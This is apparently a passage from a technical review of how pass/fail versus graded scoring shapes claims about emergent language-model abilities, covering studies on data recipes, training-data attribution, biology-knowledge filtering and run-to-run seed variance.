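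Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had pass rates of around 0.001%, and these rose steadily with size. If the pass rate follows exp(-cN^-α), as the argument about tokens implies, then log(-log(pass rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line. They used this relationship to predict the largest model's pass rate on a code-writing test before training it, with an error of 0.05%. On some other tasks, performance improved faster than the formula predicts, though still smoothly. They call this accelerated emergence and suspect that a model may develop several internal mechanisms for the same task.

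The information about small models was therefore still present under pass/fail scoring, but ordinary tests missed it because they made too few attempts. The method works only where a guess practically never passes. Measuring a pass rate of 0.001% with a standard error of the same size takes about 100,000 attempts. If guessing passes 25% of the time, measuring a gain of 0.001 percentage points with the same standard error takes about two billion attempts.

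### The wrong options on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice answers are often a single letter, so answer length (p^L) can't explain jumps there. In the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change rank correlations with computing power, because it kept the models in the same order. The link between scores and computing power first weakened at the next step, when the software rescaled the probabilities over the available options. In 82 to 90% of comparisons across benchmarks and model families, depending on how the researchers measured correlation, the metrics followed the same order, from log-likelihood, which was most closely related to computing power, to right-or-wrong marks, which were least related.

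Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model is marked right. If one wrong option gets all 0.6, the model is marked wrong, although the log-likelihood of the correct answer is the same. The model is always marked right when the correct answer's probability is above 0.5, and never when it is below 0.25. In between, the result depends on the probability of the most likely wrong option.

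Such fluctuations don't cancel out over a long test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option. The average probability on wrong options is a poor guide to any particular question. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct and the incorrect options. Even when the probability on the correct option was the same, the probability on the incorrect ones could differ by several orders of magnitude.

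This matters for attribution because very different training changes can affect the mark. As we have seen, the correct option's probability can double while the answer stays wrong. An answer can also become right without the correct option becoming any more probable. If the correct option has a probability of 0.10 and its main rival 0.12, lowering the rival's probability to 0.08 is enough. A tester who sees only the marks will credit the change that lowered the rival's probability and not the one that doubled the correct option's.

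### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defended emergence by comparing models at the same pretraining loss instead of the same size. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested them at regular intervals on 12 datasets, and trained 28 smaller models for comparison.

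On eight datasets, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. These were MMLU, the Chinese exam questions in C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. The threshold was roughly the same for all three model sizes. Du and colleagues describe the improvement after it as gradual, so scores began to rise at the threshold but did not jump to a high level.

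For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with two graded metrics. The probability of the correct answer began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect any ability to answer the questions. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5 if the correct letters are evenly distributed, and a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being confident in its guesses. The score began to improve beyond 0.75 at the same threshold as the other metric.

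Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LaMDA's Brier scores. They infer that the 2023 figures had been divided by the number of options, which would put the chance level at 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks shown. Against those levels, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance. If the inference is correct, the smooth curve mostly reflected how small models spread their guesses and is weak evidence against emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that this reply shifts the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how it compares with a suitable baseline.

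Du and colleagues' own metrics still have the multiple-choice problem. The Brier score depends on the wrong options, and so does the probability of the correct answer once it is rescaled so that chance is 25%. Neither metric rounds answers to right or wrong, but both are calculated after the step where Schaeffer and colleagues saw the link to scale weaken. Du and colleagues reported no graded metric for GSM8K, which is scored by exact match after several steps of reasoning, so the p^L argument could explain some or all of the bend there.

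The obvious alternative is the probability of the correct option before any rescaling. Xia and colleagues had found that a measure of this kind improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reject it because the wrong options also become more probable during training, and their probabilities diverge from that of the correct option only late. They have a point, since a model that raises all four options from 0.02 to 0.10 has probably learned what an answer looks like but not which one is correct. The raw probability is smooth partly because it doesn't measure the ability to choose between options, and any metric that does has to depend on the wrong options.

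### Flat averages and opposite trends

A flat stretch in a graded score can also hide changes that cancel each other out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability. Scores on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic task still rose sharply, but scores on a task with questions in Persian, which had jumped under the original scoring, improved smoothly.

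They then sorted the questions by difficulty. As models got larger, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly offset each other in the smaller models, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving. One hard question was about which way heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't" and 0.18 to the correct one, apparently because they had learned some of the relevant physics but not how to handle the negation.

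Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the performance of the same small models whose trends they plotted, so part of the contrast between easy and hard questions results from that choice. Still, their result is a reason not to treat a flat average as proof that training had no effect. A change that helps on half of the questions and hurts on the other half can leave even an average of graded scores unchanged.

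Some jumps can be predicted without settling which metric is right. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses models from before a jump to forecast when performance will take off. For MMLU and GSM8K, the forecasts worked with models trained on as little as about a quarter of the computing power used for the first model past the jump. For two other benchmarks, they needed about half.

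Some evidence of abrupt change doesn't depend on a benchmark. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of language, including vocabulary and word length, changed abruptly at the same point in training. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that metrics explain only some reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples and inside the models. Some jumps also persist when researchers repeat the same training run. The review leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Zhao suggests further checks before anyone claims emergence, such as varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before performance does.

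### From a jump to a cause

If pass/fail scoring makes a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, changes made over several models may each have contributed to the improvement. Looking for the cause only in what changed between the last model that failed and the first that passed could miss the earlier contributions.

The Persian questions may be an example. Models other than Google's PaLM had done poorly on them, and PaLM did well once it reached 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that the task required both PaLM's training data and that scale. Wu and Lo's smooth curve makes a strict requirement less plausible, because models were improving before their scores rose. PaLM's data may still have contributed a lot to a gradual improvement.

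Wei and colleagues were more cautious about a similar comparison. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both with more than twice as many parameters, did not. They suggested that PaLM might have benefited from more multilingual and code data, or from splitting numbers into separate digits, but nobody had tested these differences separately because doing so would have cost too much. The older models' near-chance scores also made it hard to tell how large a difference these factors had to explain.

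Preparation for a test can also be mistaken for an effect of scale. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined how developers use their knowledge of a test when they train a model. Even without leaked questions, a developer can, for example, add data in the same multiple-choice format. The researchers adjusted for this preparation by giving all the models the same additional training on task-related data before testing them. Most of the emergent behaviour then disappeared, including cases that the choice of metric could not explain. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale, and older and newer models followed the same curve. Much of the apparent effect of scale, or of better design in newer models, seems to have come from familiarity with the kind of test. Re-scoring the original outputs could not have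 shown this, because the smaller models needed further training before their ability appeared in their outputs.

A smooth curve doesn't identify the cause either. In the Cerebras-GPT family, one of the five that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, the developers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Model size and the amount of data therefore rise together, and their effects can't be separated even if the score tracks computing power perfectly. The Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so researchers can study the effect of size with the amount of data held fixed. But the models were all trained on the same collection of text, so comparing them can't show which parts of that text mattered.

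Du and colleagues come closer to a causal answer because they trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size, which suggests that size and the amount of data improved performance mainly by lowering the loss. But loss is a result of training that developers cannot set directly, and every run used the same mixture of data. To find out whether code or textbooks were responsible for an ability, a developer would have to change the mixture and train again.

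## Experiments that change the training data

Experiments that change only the training data are the most direct test of what a scoring rule reveals or hides, because the cause is known. Most of them use small models to save computing power.

### Twenty-five data recipes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models, one for every combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. A recipe is a collection of text and the processing applied to it. Some recipes are well-known public collections, and others are altered versions, such as a collection without its code, a mixture of two collections, or only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. Their settings and amount of training text varied with model size but not with recipe.

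The amount of text was fixed for each size, so a recipe without code contained more of everything else. Comparing it with the full recipe therefore measures the effect of replacing code with other text.

Magnusson and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer can choose data for a large model by training small ones. For any two recipes, they defined the better one as the recipe whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy, averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models favour the same recipe:

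decision accuracy = pairs that small and large models rank the same way / all pairs

Twenty-five recipes form 300 pairs, and guessing would identify the better recipe in about half of them. On the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which recipe would be better for the large models in about 80% of pairs. This took about 2% of the computing power needed to train the large models. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend across several sizes did no better for the computing power they used.

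### Five scores from the same probabilities

Magnusson and colleagues then tried other scores for the small models. The five scores below are calculated from the probabilities a model gives the answer options, usually adjusted for each option's length. The last two columns show the unadjusted scores for the example from the start of this report, in which the larger model gave the correct option twice the probability that the smaller one did but still got the question wrong.

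| Score | Calculation | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct option | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Total probability | Sum over all the options | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Normalised probability | Correct probability divided by total probability | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Margin | Correct probability minus that of the strongest wrong option | -0.02 | -0.01 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option is the most probable, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

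Only two of the four graded scores, correct probability and total probability, led to better decisions than accuracy, which suggests that the cut-off is not the whole problem. They did so on five of the ten benchmarks, when the models were small, while normalised probability and margin behaved much like accuracy. On the other five, all the scores performed about equally well. Normalised probability, margin and accuracy all penalise a model for giving probability to wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues also saw the link between scores and computing power weaken when they took wrong options into account.

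The success of total probability is odd, because a model's total would be the same whichever option was correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text about the subject the model was trained on, since a model trained on a lot of it will assign fairly high probability even to the wrong answers. A graded score can therefore help a developer choose data even if it doesn't measure the ability to answer questions.

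Benchmarks also differed greatly in how much computing power a good decision required. With plain accuracy, results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable from models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computing power. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, required far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, decisions were hardly better than guesses until they were based on partly trained full-size models.

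With the probability scores, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two code-writing tests at 0.01% of the target's computing power, roughly what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters. Graded scoring helped most clearly on the code tests. The small models rarely passed them, so decisions based on accuracy were little better than guessing. The probabilities these models gave to correct solutions still depended on the training data, and using them raised decision accuracy to about 80%.

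The spread in scores between recipes and the noise between runs of the same recipe with different seeds partly explain which scores worked. Scoring by the probability of the correct answer often increased the spread or reduced the noise.

Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's computing power, accuracy, normalised probability and margin tended to overtake correct probability and total probability, which sometimes got worse.

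### Accuracy as the target

The late recovery of accuracy is partly a result of the study's design. The study defines the better recipe as the one with higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters, so accuracy has a built-in advantage as a predictor when the smaller models are close to that size. The study tests which small-scale score best predicts right-or-wrong results at full size, not which score best measures the effect of the data.

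On two mathematics benchmarks, neither accuracy nor correct probability in the small models predicted well which recipes would give the large models higher accuracy. When Magnusson and colleagues used the small models' correct probability to predict the large models' correct probability instead, decision accuracy rose above 80%. The recipes may have had a consistent effect on mathematical ability across model sizes that right-or-wrong scoring was too coarse to show. But the probabilities might instead reflect familiarity with mathematical writing, which would also carry over from small models to large ones. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether the change of target is justified.

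Decision accuracy is itself a pass/fail measure. It scores the prediction for each pair of recipes as right or wrong, whether the large models differ by ten percentage points or a tenth of a point. This does little harm if the aim is to choose data, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal recipes barely affects the model's performance. But attribution requires the size of the effect, which decision accuracy doesn't measure.

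### An expert's solution, token by token

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, reused the DataDecide models. They gave each small model a step-by-step solution written by a much larger model and recorded what the small model predicted at every token, instead of asking it to answer the questions. From these predictions they calculated ten measures, such as the loss and the rank of the solution's actual next token. They weighted the tokens in eight ways for each measure, which gave 80 scores.

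The best of these scores reached a decision accuracy above 85% with models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computing power. Developers who ranked the recipes by the small models' benchmark accuracy would need more than a tenth of the target's computing power to match that accuracy, or roughly 10,000 times as much.

The winning score, top-5 accuracy, is pass/fail for each token. The model gets 1 if the solution's next token is among its five most probable tokens and 0 otherwise, so a token ranked second counts the same as one ranked fifth. The score is an average of these results that gives common tokens more weight. Each solution has up to 1,000 tokens to score, and even a very small model gets some of them right. The small models' benchmark accuracy was uninformative largely because whole questions were too hard for them. Scoring individual tokens solved that problem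 by providing easier items, even though it kept the cut-off.

The 85% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues chose the best of 80 candidate scores after seeing the results. Another of their experiments, in which they ranked 18 existing reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, suggests how much such a choice can matter. When they used all the models' actual results to choose the best single score, its rank correlation with those results averaged 0.62. When they chose it using only some of the models and benchmarks, the correlation on the remaining benchmarks averaged 0.54. A weighted combination of all 80 scores reached 0.81 under the same kind of check, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general web text.

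They also used early results from a single training run to forecast its final accuracy on ten benchmarks, about 18 times further into training. Forecasts from their scores had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. However, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from loss. No single score was best in all three experiments.

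### A graded score that favours the wrong model

Perplexity is a standard graded score that rises and falls with the loss, so lower values mean better predictions of text. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found that it can be worse than useless for comparing training changes. They continued the training of a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, varying the mixture of text, its filtering and labelling, and the training objective. Some objectives had the model predict the next token, others had it fill gaps in a passage, and some combined the two. The researchers then fine-tuned every variant (gave it further training on particular tasks) and checked whether scores from before fine-tuning had predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs:

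| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with documents supplied | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on filled gaps | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Benchmark score on questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Next-token perplexity picked the better model less than half of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it systematically favoured the wrong one. The training objective is a likely reason, because training a model to fill gaps can make it worse at predicting the next token but a better starting point for fine-tuning. Anyone who used next-token perplexity to decide which training change had helped would often have credited the wrong one, even though perplexity has no pass/fail cut-off.

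The best simple predictor overall was an ordinary benchmark score, measured with five worked examples in the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to combine all their scores, it chose correctly in about 75% of pairs. Perplexity contributed to that result, probably because the classifier learned to treat good perplexity as a bad sign.

### Credit for single training examples

Comparisons between recipes can't show which documents within a recipe mattered. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. One could measure this by removing the example and retraining, but a single example seldom makes enough difference to detect above the noise.

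Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, got round this by removing many examples at once, at random. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories with 50,000 images for training. In one of them, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images. For each test image, they then fitted a regression that they called a datamodel:

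predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₅₀₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀₀

Here x₁ is 1 if a network's training data included the first training image and 0 if not, and the weight w₁ estimates how much that image adds to the score. Each network was trained on a random subset of the images, so nothing confounds the comparison, but the method assumes that the images' contributions to the score are additive.

Ilyas and colleagues rejected the obvious score, correctness, which is 1 if the network classifies the test image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. They rejected it because it ignores how confident the network is and because this kind of regression is not designed for outcomes with only two values. Worse, more than 30% of the test images were either right in every network or wrong in every network. Correctness never varies for these images, so the regression can't attribute the result to any training image.

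They used the margin instead, which they defined as the network's raw score for the correct category minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. The network is right when the margin is above zero, so the margin is the graded score Z from earlier sections, with the cut-off t at 0. Suppose a test image has a margin of 9 and a group of similar training images accounts for 4 of it. Removing the group lowers the margin to 5, but the network is still right, so measuring only correctness would miss the group's contribution.

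Not every graded score suited the method. Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same subset of the data and checked whether each score followed a bell curve across the networks, which would suit their regression. The margin did for most images, but the probability of the correct category and the loss almost never did.

In DataDecide, by contrast, the margin had little advantage over accuracy. Networks trained on half of CIFAR-10 are about 90% accurate, so many of their answers never change, but the margin between raw scores still varies when the answer doesn't. DataDecide's smallest models, however, often did little better than guessing, and its margin was a difference between probabilities, which depended heavily on how those models spread probability across the possible answers.

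Ilyas and colleagues tested the weights by retraining without the training images that had the largest estimated contributions. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 of these training images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make the network misclassify the test image. They could therefore use the margin to identify the data a correct answer depended on, even though correctness itself had been a poor basis for the regression.

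The experiments used nearly four million networks, which would be infeasible with large language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) applied ideas from data attribution with less computation, using them to choose what to remove from the training data. They tried to prevent language models from acquiring medical capabilities and found that filtering out individual tokens reduced those capabilities as much as filtering out whole documents, with less damage to other capabilities. For their largest models, they report that token filtering slowed learning of medical material 7,000-fold, measured in computing power.

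### Filtering out biological threats

The *Deep Ignorance* experiment shows how much the scoring can matter for a dangerous capability. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biological vocabulary, in some cases only if a classifier also flagged the document. They replaced what they removed to keep the number of training tokens the same.

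The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Some of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, and three other language models got 50 to 55% right without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly and used the other 868 for the multiple-choice test.

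There was also a completion test, which gave the model each question without the answer options. The software calculated the log-probability of each of the four answers separately, adjusted it for length, and counted the answer with the highest adjusted value as the model's choice. This test used only the 1,076 questions that make sense without the options.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models | Guessing |
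|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0 to 36.8% | 25% |
| Completion | 36.3% | 24.4 to 26.8% | 25% |

On the completion test, the filters seem to have removed nearly all of the knowledge it measures. On the multiple-choice test, they removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Both tests score each question right or wrong, so the different conclusions come from the format and, to some extent, from the different questions.

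The multiple-choice result could mean the filtered models still knew some of the biology. They could also have picked up clues from the options, since the researchers set aside only the questions that all three of the other models had guessed. *Deep Ignorance* gives good evidence against another explanation, that filtering left the models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, both improved by about two percentage points and the gap between them stayed almost the same.

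Setting aside the guessable questions also affects the estimate. The strictest filter lowered accuracy from 73% to 49% on those questions, and from 43% to 35% on the remaining 868. In both cases, it removed roughly half of the advantage over guessing. But the large fall on the guessable questions suggests that some of the guessing relied on biological knowledge, for example to rule out an implausible option, so a question that a model can answer without reading it may still test what the model knows.

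A model that scores near 25% on the completion test may still know some of the answers. The model with the strictest filter scored 24.4% on 1,076 questions, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Its true rate could be as high as 27%, which is what a model would score if it knew about one answer in 37 and guessed the rest. A model could also know 10% of the answers and score 25% overall if misleading options lowered its score on the other questions to 17%. For a dangerous subject, the few answers a model knows might matter more than its overall score.

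Pass/fail scoring also doesn't measure how close the filtered models came to the right answers. Two filtered models could both score near 25% even if one ranks the correct answer a close second on most questions and the other consistently gives it a much lower probability than the wrong ones. The first might need much less further training to acquire the knowledge, though the probabilities alone wouldn't prove it.

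The log-probability of the correct answer alone would be hard to interpret, because filtering out documents full of virological terms will likely lower the probability of all such terms, in right and wrong answers alike. The correct answer's share of the four probabilities would largely remove this vocabulary effect, but as usual it also depends on the wrong options. The researchers have released the models, so other testers can calculate both figures and see whether they agree.

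## Experiments that repeat training with different random seeds

Two training runs with the same data, size and settings can produce different models, because each run starts from random weights and usually processes its data in a random order. Both are determined by a number called the random seed. Magnusson and colleagues used three seeds for each data recipe, but many studies train only one model per setting. Experiments with far more seeds have found skills that some runs learn almost completely and others hardly at all, and a pass/fail record may describe such skills well.

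### Hundreds of copies of the same small model

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than any in the training data. In one task, a model counted from one number to another, over at most 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. In the other, it added numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. For each model size, they trained 250 models on counting and 200 on addition, changing only the seed. They scored the answers by exact match.

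On addition, every run failed at the smallest model sizes. In somewhat larger models, the results were bimodal, meaning they split into two clusters, with some runs near zero accuracy and others highly accurate. As the models grew further, more of the runs were highly accurate.

Zhao and colleagues therefore look separately at how many runs succeed and how well the successful ones do. If failed runs score about zero, then

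average score ≈ chance of success × average score of successful runs

Suppose 40% of runs learn the method and score 60% on average, while the rest score 0, so the overall average is 24%. A training change that raises this to 36% could have increased the share of runs that learn the method to 60%, or increased those runs' average score to 90%. The change affects whether a model learns the method in the first case, and how well the model applies it in the second.

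On addition, both quantities mostly rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Anyone who trains one model per size will usually get a result from the larger cluster, so they are likely to see a jump at about that point. With some seeds, scores rose almost linearly with model size, and with others they jumped.

Even across hundreds of runs, the upper cluster appeared abruptly, at three layers in models of fixed width. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The 2026 version of the paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, stresses that the cluster appears at sizes well below those at which most runs succeed. A single failed run therefore doesn't show that a model of that size is too small.

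The counting results show how an average can mislead. As the models got wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose again, but the average among runs with accuracy above 50% improved throughout. Over part of the range of widths, wider models were less likely to learn to count further than in training, but those that learned it did it better. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) concluded that depth affects the chance of success and width affects the quality of successful runs. The counting results don't fit that division, because width also changed the chance of success.

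### Two clusters under a graded score

Exact-match scoring can split runs into two clusters even when their per-token error rates have a single peak. Suppose the logarithm of the error rate is normally distributed across runs, with a median error rate of 1.7% and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If errors are independent, about 36% of the runs will get a 40-token answer entirely right less than 20% of the time, and about 31% will do so more than 80% of the time. Only a third will fall in between.

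Zhao and colleagues checked for this with a graded score. For each test answer, they found the token on which the model had the largest loss, and then averaged these losses over all the answers:

score = average over answers of the largest value of -log P(correct token)

They used the largest loss because errors are rare, and an average over tokens would hide them. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 at 39 positions and 0.01 at the fortieth, the average probability is 97%, but the model almost never gets the whole answer right. The largest loss, 4.6, comes from the fortieth position and changes smoothly as the model improves.

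The two clusters remained under this score, most clearly for addition. For counting, the failed runs were more spread out. The score has no cut-off, so a cut-off can't have produced the clusters. Changing the scale can still create or remove a peak, as the error-rate example shows. The most convincing evidence of two clusters is therefore a range with hardly any runs, because stretching the scale can widen or narrow this gap but can't put runs into it.

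### Benchmark questions and grammar

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 20 times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

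The MMLU results also formed clusters. With 10% MMLU data in the mixture, the clusters persisted when performance was measured by loss instead of accuracy, and a dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, gave p < 0.001. With 5% MMLU data, clusters among the weaker models appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy. The distribution of loss on the training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak.

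Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU to the ability to answer in the required format, not to knowledge of the subjects. If they are right, models from high-scoring runs may have no more knowledge of history or chemistry than models from low-scoring runs, and a developer who credits the training data with teaching those subjects has misidentified the skill the model learned.

In another experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, English speakers move "will", the main auxiliary verb. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that bark will run?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules, but the researchers varied the share of the other sentences that favoured the English rule. When 10% of them did, some of the 80 runs scored 0% on new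 questions that distinguish the rules, and others scored 80 to 100%. Even when all of them did, a few runs learned the simpler rule.

The data therefore changed the chance that a model would learn the English rule but did not guarantee it. Runs that scored 0% had consistently applied the wrong rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they followed neither rule reliably, whereas most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could come from models that each score about 70% or from a mix of models that score 100% and 0%.

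### Sudden gains from attention patterns

When a language model predicts a token, components called attention heads determine how much it uses each earlier token. A head's attention pattern is sparse if it concentrates on a few tokens. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects random, sudden gains in capability to learning these patterns.

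Researchers studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size and copies of each model saved during training. The four tasks included repeating a string and continuing a numbered list. On string repetition, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The larger models tended to learn earlier, though the timing varied from run to run.

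The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, so pass/fail scoring did not create the jump. For most of training, however, the copies were saved 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would have looked just as sudden.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first copy that could do a task and inserted them into the previous copy, which could not. Changing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two copies. They had chosen those heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the change may recover less on other prompts. For string repetition in the largest model, the important heads for two different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random.

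The researchers made a second intervention during training, on artificial tasks with known rules. In one task, the model had to predict how a row of 512 cells would change, where each cell depended only on its neighbours. Normally, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bias that directed its attention to the relevant cells, it learned the task almost immediately.

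These experiments are good evidence that attention patterns were the bottleneck. The evidence for why larger Pythia models did better is weaker. Those models learned the patterns earlier and succeeded more often, but they differ from the smaller ones in several ways, and nobody experimentally changed how quickly they learned the patterns. Baherwani and colleagues did vary the number of attention heads on its own in the artificial tasks, and found that more heads improved learning.

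Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain mathematically why such learning can stall and then accelerate. In their simplified model, one token in a sequence of T tokens matters, and attention is at first spread evenly, so that token gets a share of only 1/T. The rest of the model therefore learns from it slowly, and attention can't improve until the rest has learned something. Once both have begun to improve, each speeds up the other. The length of the initial plateau is roughly proportional to

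T√d / B

where d is the number of values that represent each token and B is how many times the relevant token appears in the sequence. In small transformers (the type of model behind most language models), the exponents were different, but repetition still helped. Doubling B shortened the plateau by about 43%.

A change in the data can therefore make a sudden gain happen earlier. If training stops at a fixed step, a model trained without that change may still be on the plateau before the gain and fail the test. The cause of the gain may also occur well before the gain itself. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models gradually learned useful internal features before their performance suddenly improved.

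### Cause or luck

Suppose a training factor raises the chance that a run learns a skill from 30% to 60%. A developer trains some models with the factor and as many without it, and counts the successes in each group:

| Runs per version | More successes with the factor | Equal | Fewer with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 24% | 12% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% | 5% |

With one run per version, the developer will probably miss the benefit or see apparent harm. They would need about 40 runs per version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

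Graded scores would hardly reduce that number. If successful runs score about 95 and failed ones about 5, the exact score adds little to knowing which cluster a run belongs to, and a cut-off anywhere between the two clusters gives the same passes and fails. With bell-shaped scores, by contrast, a cut-off discards at least 36% of the information. Graded scores are still useful for testing whether the factor makes successful runs better.

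Repeated runs also can't show why one particular model succeeded. In this example, the chance that a successful model with the factor would have failed without it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Reusing the seed doesn't solve this when the factor is size because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the problem in a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, that was fine-tuned to reason in Greek with three different seeds. Two runs scored about 76% on average and the third 68.7%. This difference was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or training recipe. In the weak run, the model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% in one of the better runs. Some of the lost marks may therefore reflect a failure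 to follow the format rather than weaker reasoning. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often such a failure happens.

### Discrete steps under a smooth average

Graded scores can hide all-or-nothing learning if they average over many skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn indivisible skills, called quanta, in order of usefulness. It assumes that the frequency with which a model needs its kth most useful skill is proportional to k^-(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Under this assumption, the avoidable loss that remains after a model has learned n skills is roughly proportional to n^-α. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of skills reduces that loss by about 24%, whether the model starts with 100 skills or 10,000. The loss curve looks smooth because each new skill lowers the loss only slightly.

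Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular binary digits was odd or even. Its loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each one, while the average loss fell smoothly.

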